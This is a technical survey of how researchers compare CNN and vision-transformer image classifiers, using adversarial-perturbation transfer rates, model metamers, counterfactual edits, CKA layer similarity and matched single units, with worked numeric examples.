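Security researchers have run this kind of test for years, using edits that nobody is meant to notice. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels, chosen to make a network give the wrong label. A common recipe, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

where $L$ measures the network's error on the correct label, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls every pixel back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value.

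Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured how often such perturbations transfer. For each pair of networks, they took 1,000 images that both labelled correctly, perturbed them to fool one network, and counted how many the other then mislabelled. They tried three attacks and kept the highest transfer rate. The table gives some of their ImageNet results in per cent, with pixels allowed to change by up to 6% of their full range.

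| Made for | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT-50x1 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9 | – | 40.0 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| BiT-50x1 | 9.8 | 8.4 | – | 24.7 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 55.3 | – | 86.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 54.1 | 89.4 | – |

Nearly nine in ten perturbations transfer between the two ViTs or between the two ordinary ResNets. About one in four or five transfer from ResNets to ViTs, and almost twice that share transfer from ViTs to ResNets. The angle between the networks' gradients can't explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. The ResNets were less accurate than the ViTs, and their predictions may simply have been easier to change.

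Perturbations made for BiT, a ResNet-style CNN pretrained on a larger collection of photographs, fool ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time. That is hardly more often than perturbations made for ResNet-50 fool ViT-B/16, so two CNNs can differ as much on this test as a CNN and a transformer. Extra pretraining doesn't fully explain this, because the ViTs also had it and BiT's perturbations transfer to them worst of all.

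Mahmood and colleagues included a seed baseline on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Perturbations made for one ResNet-56 fooled an independently trained copy 85.9% of the time, a deeper ResNet 87.2% and ViT-B/16 only 9.0%. Going deeper cost nothing, and going to a transformer cost nearly everything. (For the ViT, the copy's rate was 99.6%. The two copies probably started from the same pretrained weights, which would make that baseline too high.)

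A broader comparison comes from Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. They took 69 ImageNet networks with similar accuracy, left out any that had used extra training data or distillation, and scored every pair by

$$S(A,B) = \ln\left(100\cdot\frac{r_{A\to B} + r_{B\to A}}{2}\right)$$

where $r_{A\to B}$ is the share of images on which A's perturbation fools B. Undoing the logarithm turns their average scores into approximate percentages:

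| What differs between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Optimiser settings, such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training regime, such as augmentation or self-supervision | 26% | 31% |
| Architecture (average over all pairs of the 69) | 15% | 15% |

The fall from 69% to 15% is far more than a change of seed can explain. But changing only the training regime lowers the rate to 26%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training. The 15% and 26% rates support that ranking, but some of the training regimes they tried were drastic, and the 69 networks differ in training as well as architecture. The 15% is also an average over every kind of pair, including pairs of CNNs.

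Of the design choices examined to explain the differences, the basic type (CNN, transformer or a third family built from simple layers) mattered most, but the first layer mattered about as much as normalisation or the presence of attention. ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, was in the same cluster as Swin-T, a transformer, and both start by cutting the image into 4×4-pixel patches. ViT-B with 32-pixel patches was grouped with CNNs, apart from ViT-S with 16-pixel patches.

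*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) likewise found that patch size affects transfer between transformers more than model size does. Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. Perturbations made for ViT-B/16 fooled the larger ViT-L/16 88.9% of the time but fooled ViT-B/32, which uses 32-pixel patches instead of 16-pixel ones, only 57.1% of the time. Patch size doesn't change what the image shows, so part of what transfers seems to depend on how the first layer samples the pixels.

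Transfer rates also depend on the attack. According to *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021), conventional attacks on DeiT-B, a ViT, transferred to ResNet-152 less well than attacks on VGG19 did, but an attack designed for transformers raised the rate. A low rate can therefore mean that the attack made poor use of the ViT. Baselines also differ between the two families. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports 91 to 93% transfer among ViTs and 72 to 82% among CNNs, so a rate of 75% between a CNN and a ViT would be low for a pair of ViTs but ordinary for a pair of CNNs.

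Another limitation is that these transfer rates count any wrong label. If network A labels a perturbed goldfinch image "sparrow" and network B labels it "maze", it counts as a transfer, though nothing suggests that the two networks responded to the same new feature.

### Real features that people can't read

It would be natural to dismiss these perturbations as glitches with no bearing on what networks use to recognise birds. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued the opposite. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With $y = +1$ for birds and $-1$ for everything else, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$:

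$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose a beak detector averages 0.8 on the first measure and the perturbation can lower it by 0.1, to 0.7. This feature is robust. A faint pattern of pixels averages 0.5, but the same perturbation can lower it by 2, to −1.5, so this feature is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both, since the only criterion is whether a feature helps predict the label.

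To show that such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues made small changes to each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. For example, a picture that a person would still easily recognise as a dog was labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

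With wrong labels picked at random, the new network classified 63.3% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. In a harsher version, each class had one fixed wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible object would count against it in testing. It still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must have added features that real images of the labelled class also have.

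A simple explanation of transfer is that two networks trained on similar photographs learn similar faint patterns, so a perturbation that changes those patterns fools both. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from those images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. However, five architectures is a small sample, and the study predates the ViT. Some perturbations also exploit something other than useful features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that don't transfer and from which a new network can't learn to classify real images. Their failure to transfer is consistent with the explanation.

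If this is right, transfer is evidence that two networks share faint patterns, not that they share features people can recognize, such as a beak. A ResNet and a ViT could share many faint patterns while one used beaks and the other feathers. They could also both depend on the beak and still resist perturbations made for each other, because a perturbation too small to see hardly changes the beak. The 24% transfer from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 is therefore compatible with nearly any amount of agreement on recognizable features.

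Some researchers distinguish less sharply between robust and non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, the faint patterns two networks share might be evidence about whether they also share visible ones.

Another account starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Slightly activating many unrelated features can then add up to a strong false signal for "cat". *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested this in small networks and found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts when features did not overlap. It attributes transfer to correlations in the training data, which lead separate networks to arrange their features similarly and so have similar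 overlaps. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) extends the experiments to a ResNet18 and describes superposition as at least one cause of adversarial examples. On this account, a perturbation can transfer without containing any pattern that belongs to cats. But if overlap were the only cause, it would also have to explain how a network trained on mislabelled dogs learned to recognise real cats.

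### Networks that resist faint perturbations

A researcher who wants edits to test visible features can use adversarial training to remove much of the network's reliance on faint ones. This method perturbs the images during training and teaches the network to give the correct label anyway. The resulting "robust" networks tend to have perceptually aligned gradients, so a change that raises the goldfinch score looks more like adding parts of a goldfinch and less like noise.

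Ilyas and colleagues analyse why in a problem with two classes, whose images scatter around the means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$. The best ordinary classifier has a gradient in the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which gives more weight to pixels with less scatter, even if the classes barely differ there. For example, take two pixels with $\mu = (1, 0.2)$ and variances 1 and 0.01. The gradient points along $(1, 20)$, so it lies almost entirely in the second pixel, where the classes differ less, and its cosine with $\mu$ is only 0.24. Robust training behaves roughly as if every pixel were noisier. Adding 1 to both variances changes the gradient to about $(0.50, 0.20)$ and raises the cosine to 0.98, so an edit along this gradient moves the image towards the average member of the other class.

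Perturbations made with robust networks also transfer better. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained robust versions of 36 CNN and ViT architectures and compared them with standard versions. They made perturbations with four small networks and tested them on eight larger ones. The table shows the larger networks' accuracy on the perturbed images, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

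| Perturbations made with | Robust networks tested | Standard networks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Robust networks | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard networks | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The advantage of robust sources holds in both columns and for transfer between CNNs and ViTs, though Awad and colleagues give the CNN-ViT figures only as a plot. For robust networks, the average for these mixed pairs can be estimated from their other numbers. Of the 32 robust pairs, 21 were CNN to CNN and averaged 9.0%, and the single ViT pair had 12.0%. If the overall average of 13.2% weights all pairs equally, the ten mixed pairs averaged about 22%. Adversarial training narrows the gap between CNNs and ViTs but doesn't close it, at least for the one small and one larger ViT tested.

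A robust ResNet is a different network from the ordinary one, so even if robust versions of a ResNet and a ViT both respond to beaks, the ordinary versions may not.

### Images that match one network from the inside

A model metamer is an image that produces almost the same internal response in a network as a photograph does but can look different to people, whereas a perturbation changes the network's response while the picture looks the same to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) start with white noise and adjust its pixels until every unit at a chosen stage of the network responds almost exactly as it does to a real photograph. All later stages then match too, so the network gives the metamer the photograph's label.

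People viewed the metamers and chose among 16 categories for each one. They did well on metamers made from early stages, because those look much like the original images. Their accuracy fell close to chance on metamers made from the last stages of all ten standard vision networks that Feather and colleagues tested. Many of these late metamers look like noise.

Other networks also generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50 or from versions trained without labels. Metamers from adversarially trained ResNet50s were clearly easier for both other networks and people to recognise, though people still found the late-stage ones harder than real photographs. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. The published averages pool all the receiving networks, so they don't show whether a ResNet's metamers are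 harder for transformers to recognise than for other CNNs.

Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has invariances of its own, meaning changes that don't affect it but do affect other networks. Networks can differ in this way and still share features, as the linear example shows. Networks A and B both give the bird $(1, 1, 1)$ a score of 7. The bird $(1, -1, 1)$ is a metamer for A, whose score stays at 7 because it doesn't depend on the wing. B's score does depend on the wing and drops to −1, even though both networks use the red face. A failed metamer therefore shows that the receiving network is sensitive to something the source network ignores, but not that the two share no features.

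Starting from noise makes the test even harder, because anything the source network doesn't respond to remains noise. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, instead start from a photograph of another class and adjust it until the network's last internal layer responds as it does to the target. With standard versions of VGG-16 and DenseNet-161, the result still looks like the starting photograph. With robust versions and a fish as the target, fins and fish texture appear, but the dark water behind the fish doesn't. This separates the features a network uses from those that only appear alongside them.

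Klabunde and colleagues retested a 2022 claim by Jones and colleagues that robust networks converge on much the same solution whatever their architecture. As robustness rose, two networks' labels agreed more on the adjusted images, which suggests more shared features, but less on ordinary photographs. Klabunde and colleagues trace the disagreement to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer brought the labels closer together. So two networks' features can become more alike even as their labels agree less often.

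*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) supports the same conclusion for ResNets and VGGs on CIFAR-10. Two ResNets ignored much the same image changes after ordinary training, but a ResNet and a VGG did so only after adversarial training.

### Edits that people can read

Counterfactual generators aim for changes a person can describe, such as a redder face. They start from the same problem as an adversarial attack:

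$$\min_x\; r(x^\star, x) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f(x), y'\big)$$

The first term keeps the new image $x$ close to the original $x^\star$, and the second pushes the classifier $f$ towards the chosen class $y'$. If $r$ measures distance in pixels, adding invisible noise usually gives the lowest total. When Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) penalised pixel distance directly in *Looking in the Mirror*, their generator learned to return the original picture with imperceptible noise that changed the label.

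Their method, Mirror-CFE, works in the classifier's own last feature layer, where the boundary between two classes is flat. With $w$ and $b$ for the differences between the two classes' weights and biases, an image with features $z_s$ moves straight towards the boundary and through it:

$$z_k = z_s - 2k\,\frac{w^{T}z_s + b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

At $k = 0.5$ the two classes tie, and at $k = 1$ their scores are exactly swapped. A trained generator turns each point on this path into a picture. Instead of the pixel penalty, it must keep the picture's relative distances to the original and to real images of the target class roughly the same as in feature space. The fixed classifier is the only source of features, so the edit closely follows that network's decision. This makes the edits suitable for comparing architectures, provided the generator hasn't hidden faint patterns among the visible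 changes.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) changes the distance $r$ instead. It measures how far an edit moves the internal responses of a robust network, so a faint perturbation is no longer a low-distance solution. An image generator, StyleGAN, supplies a path of realistic pictures from the original to a real example of the target class. The method first smooths this path under the robust distance, then pulls the endpoint back towards the original as long as the classifier under study gives the target label.

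The edits are easier to interpret, but they would make the transfer test easier to pass. The endpoint begins as an image of a real goldfinch, which any decent classifier would recognise, and the robust network and StyleGAN both influence which features change. If B also classifies an edit made for A as a goldfinch, the reason may be that the edited image contains a convincing goldfinch with all its features.

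Both methods explain one classifier at a time. Neither paper lists a test of its edits on a second architecture among its contributions.

### A transfer test with readable edits

An experiment to fill that gap could use photographs that a VGG, a ResNet, a ConvNeXt and a ViT all label correctly, and assign each photograph one target class. Every network would need several training runs with the same data and recipe. The researchers would edit each photograph once for every trained network, keep the edits the same size, and test each edited photograph on all the other networks. An edit should count as a success only if the receiving network gives the target label, but the change in the target class's score is also worth recording, because an edit can come close to producing that label without succeeding.

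The seed baseline comes from edits made for one training run and tested on another run of the same architecture. A second control uses edits of the same size that the generator makes towards the target class without a classifier. Suppose edits made for one ResNet succeed on 80% of photographs with another ResNet and 55% with a ViT. If the generator's unguided edits succeed on 50% with either network, guiding them with the first ResNet raises the success rate by 30 points on the second ResNet but only 5 on the ViT, so the 55% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

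Subtracting the original image from the edited one shows where the edit changed it. Researchers can make a mask from the tenth of the pixels that changed most, then compare the overlap between two networks' masks with how often edits made for one network also work on the other. If the edits fall in different places but transfer in both directions, that would suggest that each network responds to both features. If they fall on the same region, such as an animal's head, but don't transfer, the networks probably use different patterns there. Edits restricted to that region could help distinguish those patterns.

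## Similarity of whole layers, with and without position

Comparing two networks' internal responses is harder than comparing their outputs under masks and edits, because their channels don't correspond. Channel 17 of a ResNet has no counterpart in a ViT, and the two layers may have different widths. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) avoids matching channels by measuring how similarly each layer responds to pairs of images, then comparing those similarities between layers. For example, if a ResNet layer responds similarly to two goldfinches but differently to a fire truck, a researcher can check whether a ViT layer does too.

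### From responses to one number

Show the same $n$ images to both networks. Let $X$ hold one layer's responses, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron (in a convolutional layer, one channel at one position), and subtract each column's mean. Then $XX^T$ is an $n \times n$ table of dot products between images, however many neurons the layer has. The other network's layer $Y$ gives a table of the same size. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the two tables match:

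$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. A CKA of 1 means the tables are the same apart from scale, and 0 means no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other.

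Two layers can have a CKA of 1 even if they respond to different features. For example, network A's layer might have one neuron, which responds to beaks and gives $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ for two photographs of birds and two of trucks. Network B's layer might have two neurons, which both respond to feathers and each give the same four values. CKA is 1 because both layers represent the two birds identically and the two trucks identically. If a smooth plastic bird with a beak but no feathers replaces one of the birds, each of B's neurons gives $(1.5, -0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$ after centring, and CKA falls to 0.33.

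Reordering a layer's neurons, multiplying all their responses by the same number, or rotating the space of responses doesn't change CKA. A rotation can spread the signal of one beak neuron over hundreds of others, so CKA can't show whether either network has a single neuron for beaks. Finding that out requires matching neurons one by one.

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately made the measure ignore no more than this. They prove that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are images. The last stage of a ResNet-50 has 100,352 values per image, about twice the number of photographs in ImageNet's validation set. CKA avoids this problem. In their tests, it matched layers across networks trained from different seeds, which earlier measures failed to do.

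*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so a seed baseline is as necessary here as it is for heatmaps. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns, citing earlier work, that CKA can understate the similarity between layers of different types, which could affect any comparison of convolution with attention.

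### ViT and ResNet layers in 2021

Raghu and colleagues applied CKA to four ViTs, from ViT-B/32 to the much larger ViT-H/14, and two ResNets. Most were trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million labelled photographs. Early and late layers were much more alike in the ViTs than in the ResNets, whose layers fell into distinct stages. When they trained ViTs without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it.

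The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the upper half resembled roughly the next third. The ViT's last layers were less similar to any ResNet layer, probably because they mainly process the class token.

Attention accounts for some of the difference in the early layers. Raghu and colleagues sorted the heads in the ViT's first block by how far across the image they draw information. The shorter a head's reach, the more its responses resembled those of early ResNet layers. But the large ViTs learned short-range heads in their early layers only with the larger training set, not with ImageNet alone, so how closely a ViT resembles a CNN may also depend on its training data.

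*Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) found a related difference by comparing layers with a record of which objects tend to occur together. The ViT matched this record well by its middle layers, while the ResNet reached a comparable match only in deeper layers.

Raghu and colleagues had only one trained copy of some networks, and their ViT–ResNet comparison has no baseline showing how similar two copies of the same network are when trained from different random seeds. The pattern of which layers match is therefore more informative than the size of any one score.

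### Do tokens keep their place?

Raghu and colleagues also tested whether a token late in the network still corresponds to its own part of the image. They computed the CKA between a token from the final block and the image patch at each position. In the ViTs, tokens away from the border were most similar to their own patches, while border tokens also resembled other patches along the border. The ResNet's tokens were about equally similar to patches across a broad area, although its earlier layers were better localised.

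Much of this difference comes from the ResNet's global average pooling. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 with pooling instead of a class token, its final tokens corresponded much less closely to their own patches.

A token can keep its position and still contain little information about the class. The team trained a linear classifier on each token separately, using ten labelled images per class. Classifiers trained on late-layer tokens from ResNet-50 and the pooled ViT did well, but those trained on the standard ViT's patch tokens did poorly. In the pooled ViT, a single token worked about as well as all of them together.

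A bright corner cell in a heatmap drawn from the last grid of a network with pooling may reflect a dog in the centre of the image. In a standard ViT, a patch token's similarity to its own patch may reflect little more than the patch's colours.

### A dog on the left and a dog on the right

CKA usually treats each channel at each position as a separate neuron. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks*, show how much this ties the result to the layout of the images. With $v_{i,s}$ for the channel responses to image $i$ at position $s$, the dot product between two images is

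$$K_{ij} = \sum_s \langle v_{i,s},\, v_{j,s}\rangle$$

Suppose a grid has only two cells, and a dog gives the responses $(1, 0)$ while grass gives $(0, 1)$. One image has a dog on the left and grass on the right, and the other has the reverse. Comparing the images position by position gives $(1,0)\cdot(0,1) = 0$ for the left cells and 0 again for the right cells, so the total is 0, as if the images had nothing in common. Wald and colleagues first rearrange the second image's cells to make the total as large as possible. This pairs the two dog cells and the two grass cells, and the total is 2 out of a possible 2.

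On a real grid, an assignment algorithm finds the best rearrangement separately for each pair of images. That takes about 1.5 seconds per pair on a 64×64 grid, so Wald and colleagues mostly use an approximation that matches cells in batches and reaches about 97% of the best total.

The test used pairs of overlapping crops from the same photograph. In a ResNet18, the position-bound measure gave the two crops low similarity until the last layer, while the position-free measure detected their shared content at every depth. Similarities were lower overall in a ViT-B/16, but the position-free measure was again better at detecting the shared content.

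They also used each measure to search 5,000 video frames for the one most like a query frame. The table gives the overlap between the objects in the query and retrieved frames, where 1 is a perfect match, using cosine similarity.

| Network | Position by position | After matching positions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPSeg | 0.280 | 0.835 |
| SAM (a ViT) | 0.614 | 0.804 |
| BiT-50 (a CNN) | 0.750 | 0.846 |
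| CLIP (a ViT) | 0.784 | 0.858 |
| DINOv2 (a ViT) | 0.827 | 0.876 |

Matching helped both designs, and it helped most for CLIPSeg and SAM, which Wald and colleagues say were built for tasks that need detailed spatial output. The same object in two frames therefore often produces similar responses in different cells.

The effect on comparisons between networks is smaller. When Wald and colleagues compared ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, matching positions changed the CKA between networks by −0.175 to +0.025. Most changes were decreases, concentrated in the early layers with fine grids, and the deeper layers hardly changed. One plausible reason for the decreases is that position-bound CKA counts it as similarity when both networks represent a pair of images as having the same layout, such as sky above and ground below. Wald and colleagues did not compare a CNN with a ViT this way, so it is unknown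 how much of the similarity Raghu and colleagues found would remain.

### Same cell in both networks?

Even position-bound CKA doesn't test whether two networks represent the dog in the same place, because the sum over positions compares two images within one network. Suppose network B puts every response in the opposite cell from network A, so B's dog response is on the right whenever A's is on the left. In both networks, each of the two dog pictures still has a dot product of 2 with itself and 0 with the other, so the tables are identical and CKA is 1.

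*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) also uses toy images to show that measures that flatten the spatial grid treat scrambled feature maps as equivalent to coherent ones, provided the scrambling is the same for every image. The paper's alternative measure keeps the grid intact and allows only a shift of the whole map. The shift that best aligned convolutional layers from two networks was typically close to zero.

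That is more direct evidence of spatial agreement than any CKA score, but it is unsurprising because local filters make two CNNs unlikely to represent the dog on opposite sides of the image.

A similar test for a ResNet and a ViT would compute the CKA between one cell of the ResNet's grid and each of the ViT's tokens over many photographs. Raghu and colleagues' test is close to this, but it compares tokens with pixels instead of another network's tokens. A peak at the token for the same place would mean that the two networks hold related information there. Even a clear peak wouldn't show that either class score uses that information, so faithful heatmaps might still not overlap.

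### Do networks go through the same steps?

Two networks could also arrive at similar late layers by different routes, for example by sorting images by colour and then shape, or by shape and then colour. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, looked for such differences with a measure called information imbalance:

$$\Delta(A \to B) \approx \frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^B \mid r^A = 1\big\rangle$$

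For each of $N$ images, the calculation finds the nearest neighbour in layer A and looks up that neighbour's rank in layer B. It then averages the ranks and multiplies by $2/N$. With the 10,000 images Mahaut and Baroni used, an imbalance of 0.5 means that A's nearest neighbours rank about 2,500th in B on average. Unrelated layers would give an average rank of about 5,000 and an imbalance of 1. Unlike CKA, the measure can change when A and B are swapped. For example, a layer that retains both colour and meaning may predict the neighbours in a layer that retains only meaning better than the reverse.

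Their main comparison used four large networks.

| Network | Design | Training task | Low-level features in late layers | Late layers group images by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | transformer | classification | reduced | yes |
| ConvNeXt | CNN | classification | reduced | yes |
| DINOv2 | transformer | self-supervised learning with distillation | kept | yes |
| iGPT | transformer | predicting the next pixel | kept | hardly |

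Across designs, early layers best predicted early layers and late layers best predicted late ones, except in iGPT, whose layers are all much alike. In the early layers of all four networks, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared a low-level category with it, such as warm colours or many edges, compared with 15.2% by chance. Meaning mattered more in later layers. For one photograph of a dog, the nearest neighbours in the middle layers were mostly four-legged animals, often in the same position as the dog, while those in the late layers of every network except iGPT were dogs in more varied positions.

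The late layers look more similar in these pictures than in the measurements. For the dog, all the networks except iGPT shared two of their three nearest late-layer neighbours. But the late-layer imbalance between DINOv2 and ConvNeXt was about 0.5 in both directions, halfway between a perfect match and no relation. A minority of images with very poor ranks may account for much of that average.

The information a network keeps in its late layers seems to depend more on its training task than on its architecture. ConvNeXt and ViT both lose low-level information there, while DINOv2, a transformer like ViT, keeps it. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) also found that the training objective matters more than architecture or size for whether similarities between networks hold from one dataset to another.

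CNNs and transformers differed most clearly in how smoothly their layers change. ViT and DINOv2 change gradually, but ConvNeXt jumps. Its imbalance with its own middle layer is about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 again at layer 7. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that this may be because convolution is restricted to local information. However, ConvNeXts trained with other objectives, reported in their appendix, were markedly smoother, though still less smooth than the transformers. The networks also differ in size and training data, and none of those listed is a second training run of another, so it remains uncertain how much of the difference is due to architecture.

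### Large responses and decisive ones

The label depends on the weights that the classifier gives to the last layer's responses. CKA ignores these weights and counts large variations in response more than small ones. Suppose two networks each have two uncorrelated neurons. In both, one neuron responds to a green background and has variance 9. The other has variance 1 and responds to beaks in network A and to feather texture in network B, on photographs where the two are unrelated. CKA is then

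$$\frac{9^2}{9^2 + 1^2} = \frac{81}{82} \approx 0.99$$

If each classifier puts all its weight on the smaller neuron, the networks share no feature that affects the label. Swapping the variances lowers CKA to 1/82, or about 0.01, although the networks still respond to the same patterns.

Low similarity doesn't prove that two networks behave differently, either. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes two networks that both compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is present, but whose tables of dissimilarities are negatively correlated. This can happen when the first network has one hidden neuron for "only the first input" and one for "only the second", while the second network has one for "neither" and one for "both". These networks always give the same output, but the CKA between their hidden layers over the four possible input combinations is only 0.2.

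Trained networks show the same problem. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that computed the same complex functions looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simple ones. The simple features accounted for more of the networks' responses. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the task-irrelevant parts of a layer can completely dominate a raw comparison, and proposes removing them before comparing layers. For deep linear networks, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that similarity tables reliably reflect what networks compute only when constraints on the solution make each table unique.

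Wald and colleagues' results suggest that similar responses are a weak guide to similar labels in real classifiers too. Within each network, they measured how well the similarity of two images in the last hidden layer predicted the similarity of their class probabilities. With cosine similarity and matched positions, the strongest correlation was −0.33, for ResNet18, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. For ViT-B/16 it was −0.10. The correlations are negative because the comparison used the difference between the probabilities. If similarity in a network's last hidden layer predicts so little about its own outputs, a high CKA between a ResNet and a ViT can't establish that they label a goldfinch by the same feature.

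## Single features matched between networks

Matching single channels between networks can show whether a ResNet channel that responds to beaks has a counterpart in a ViT, which CKA can't show because it compares whole layers. If the comparison also accounts for position, a match means that the two channels respond alike at the same places in the same images. This comes closer than any of the earlier evidence to testing whether the networks highlight the same features in the same places.

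### Matching by place as well as pattern

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) searched for units in different networks that respond alike, which they called Rosetta neurons. In a CNN, a unit is a channel. In a ViT, it is one neuron in the small networks that process each token. This neuron has a value for every patch, so its values form a map, as a channel's do.

The procedure runs both networks on the same images and resizes each pair of maps to the finer of the two grids. It then computes the correlation between two units' maps $F$ and $G$ over every image $i$ and position $x$:

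$$r = \frac{\sum_{i,x}(F_{i,x}-\bar F)(G_{i,x}-\bar G)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,x}(F_{i,x}-\bar F)^2\,\sum_{i,x}(G_{i,x}-\bar G)^2}}$$

Two units, one from each network, count as a match only if each is among the $K$ units in its own network most correlated with the other. The 2023 search used $K=5$.

Suppose there is one image, and each map has four cells, listed from top left to bottom right. A ResNet unit gives $(4,0,0,0)$ and a ViT unit gives $(3,1,0,0)$. Both average 1, so their differences from the mean are $(3,-1,-1,-1)$ and $(2,0,-1,-1)$, and

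$$r = \frac{6+0+1+1}{\sqrt{12\times 6}} \approx 0.94$$

If the ViT unit's values shift one cell along, to $(0,3,1,0)$, the numerator becomes −4 and the correlation falls to −0.47. A high score therefore requires both units to respond with the same pattern in the same place.

Correlating two units matches their locations only as precisely as the coarser grid allows, so a ResNet unit that detects beaks on a 7×7 grid can still correlate well with a ViT unit that detects the feathers next to them.

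Two units can also correlate because they are active in the same place, without detecting a shared visual pattern. If a ResNet unit outputs $(2,0,2,0)$ and a ViT unit outputs $(3,0,3,0)$ for every image, their correlation is 1, but both are active in the left half whatever the image shows.

### About fifty shared concepts

The 2023 search covered eight models. Three were ResNet-50s: one trained on ImageNet labels, one trained without labels using DINO, and one trained with CLIP to match images with captions. Two were ViTs, one trained with DINO and the other a masked autoencoder (MAE) trained to fill in hidden patches. The other three were the image generators BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL. The search did not include VGG, and neither ViT was trained on class labels.

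A generator supplied 1,600 images for each search. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues matched the generator's units with units in each of the other networks and kept only the generator units that had a match in all of them. They then grouped generator units that matched each other, since several units may respond to the same thing. This typically left around 50 concepts. For images of tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, these included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone.

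*Rosetta Neurons* doesn't report how many units had no match, but the share must be large. A transformer with about 80 million parameters, roughly the size of these ViTs, has some 40,000 of these units. Even if each of the 50 concepts used ten of them, that would be just over 1%. An unmatched unit can still respond to something the other networks represent, because another network may spread the same pattern over several units.

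The search also never compares a ResNet with a ViT directly. It links them through the generator, $G$, and two units that each match the same generator unit need not match each other. The correlations only guarantee that

$$r_{AB} \ge r_{AG}\,r_{BG} - \sqrt{(1-r_{AG}^2)(1-r_{BG}^2)}$$

If a ResNet unit and a ViT unit each correlate with the same generator unit at 0.8, their correlation with each other is at least 0.28. At 0.7 each, it could be slightly negative. Matching requires no minimum correlation, so some of the ResNet–ViT links may be weak. Both networks process the same images, so computing the correlation between the two units directly would show how strong each link is.

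Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues warn that their method can pick up features that merely occur together. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, a StyleGAN-XL unit and its match in the DINO ResNet both respond where the tongue would normally be. The two units, which would otherwise seem to detect tongues, may instead respond to the lower part of the muzzle, or each to a different part of it.

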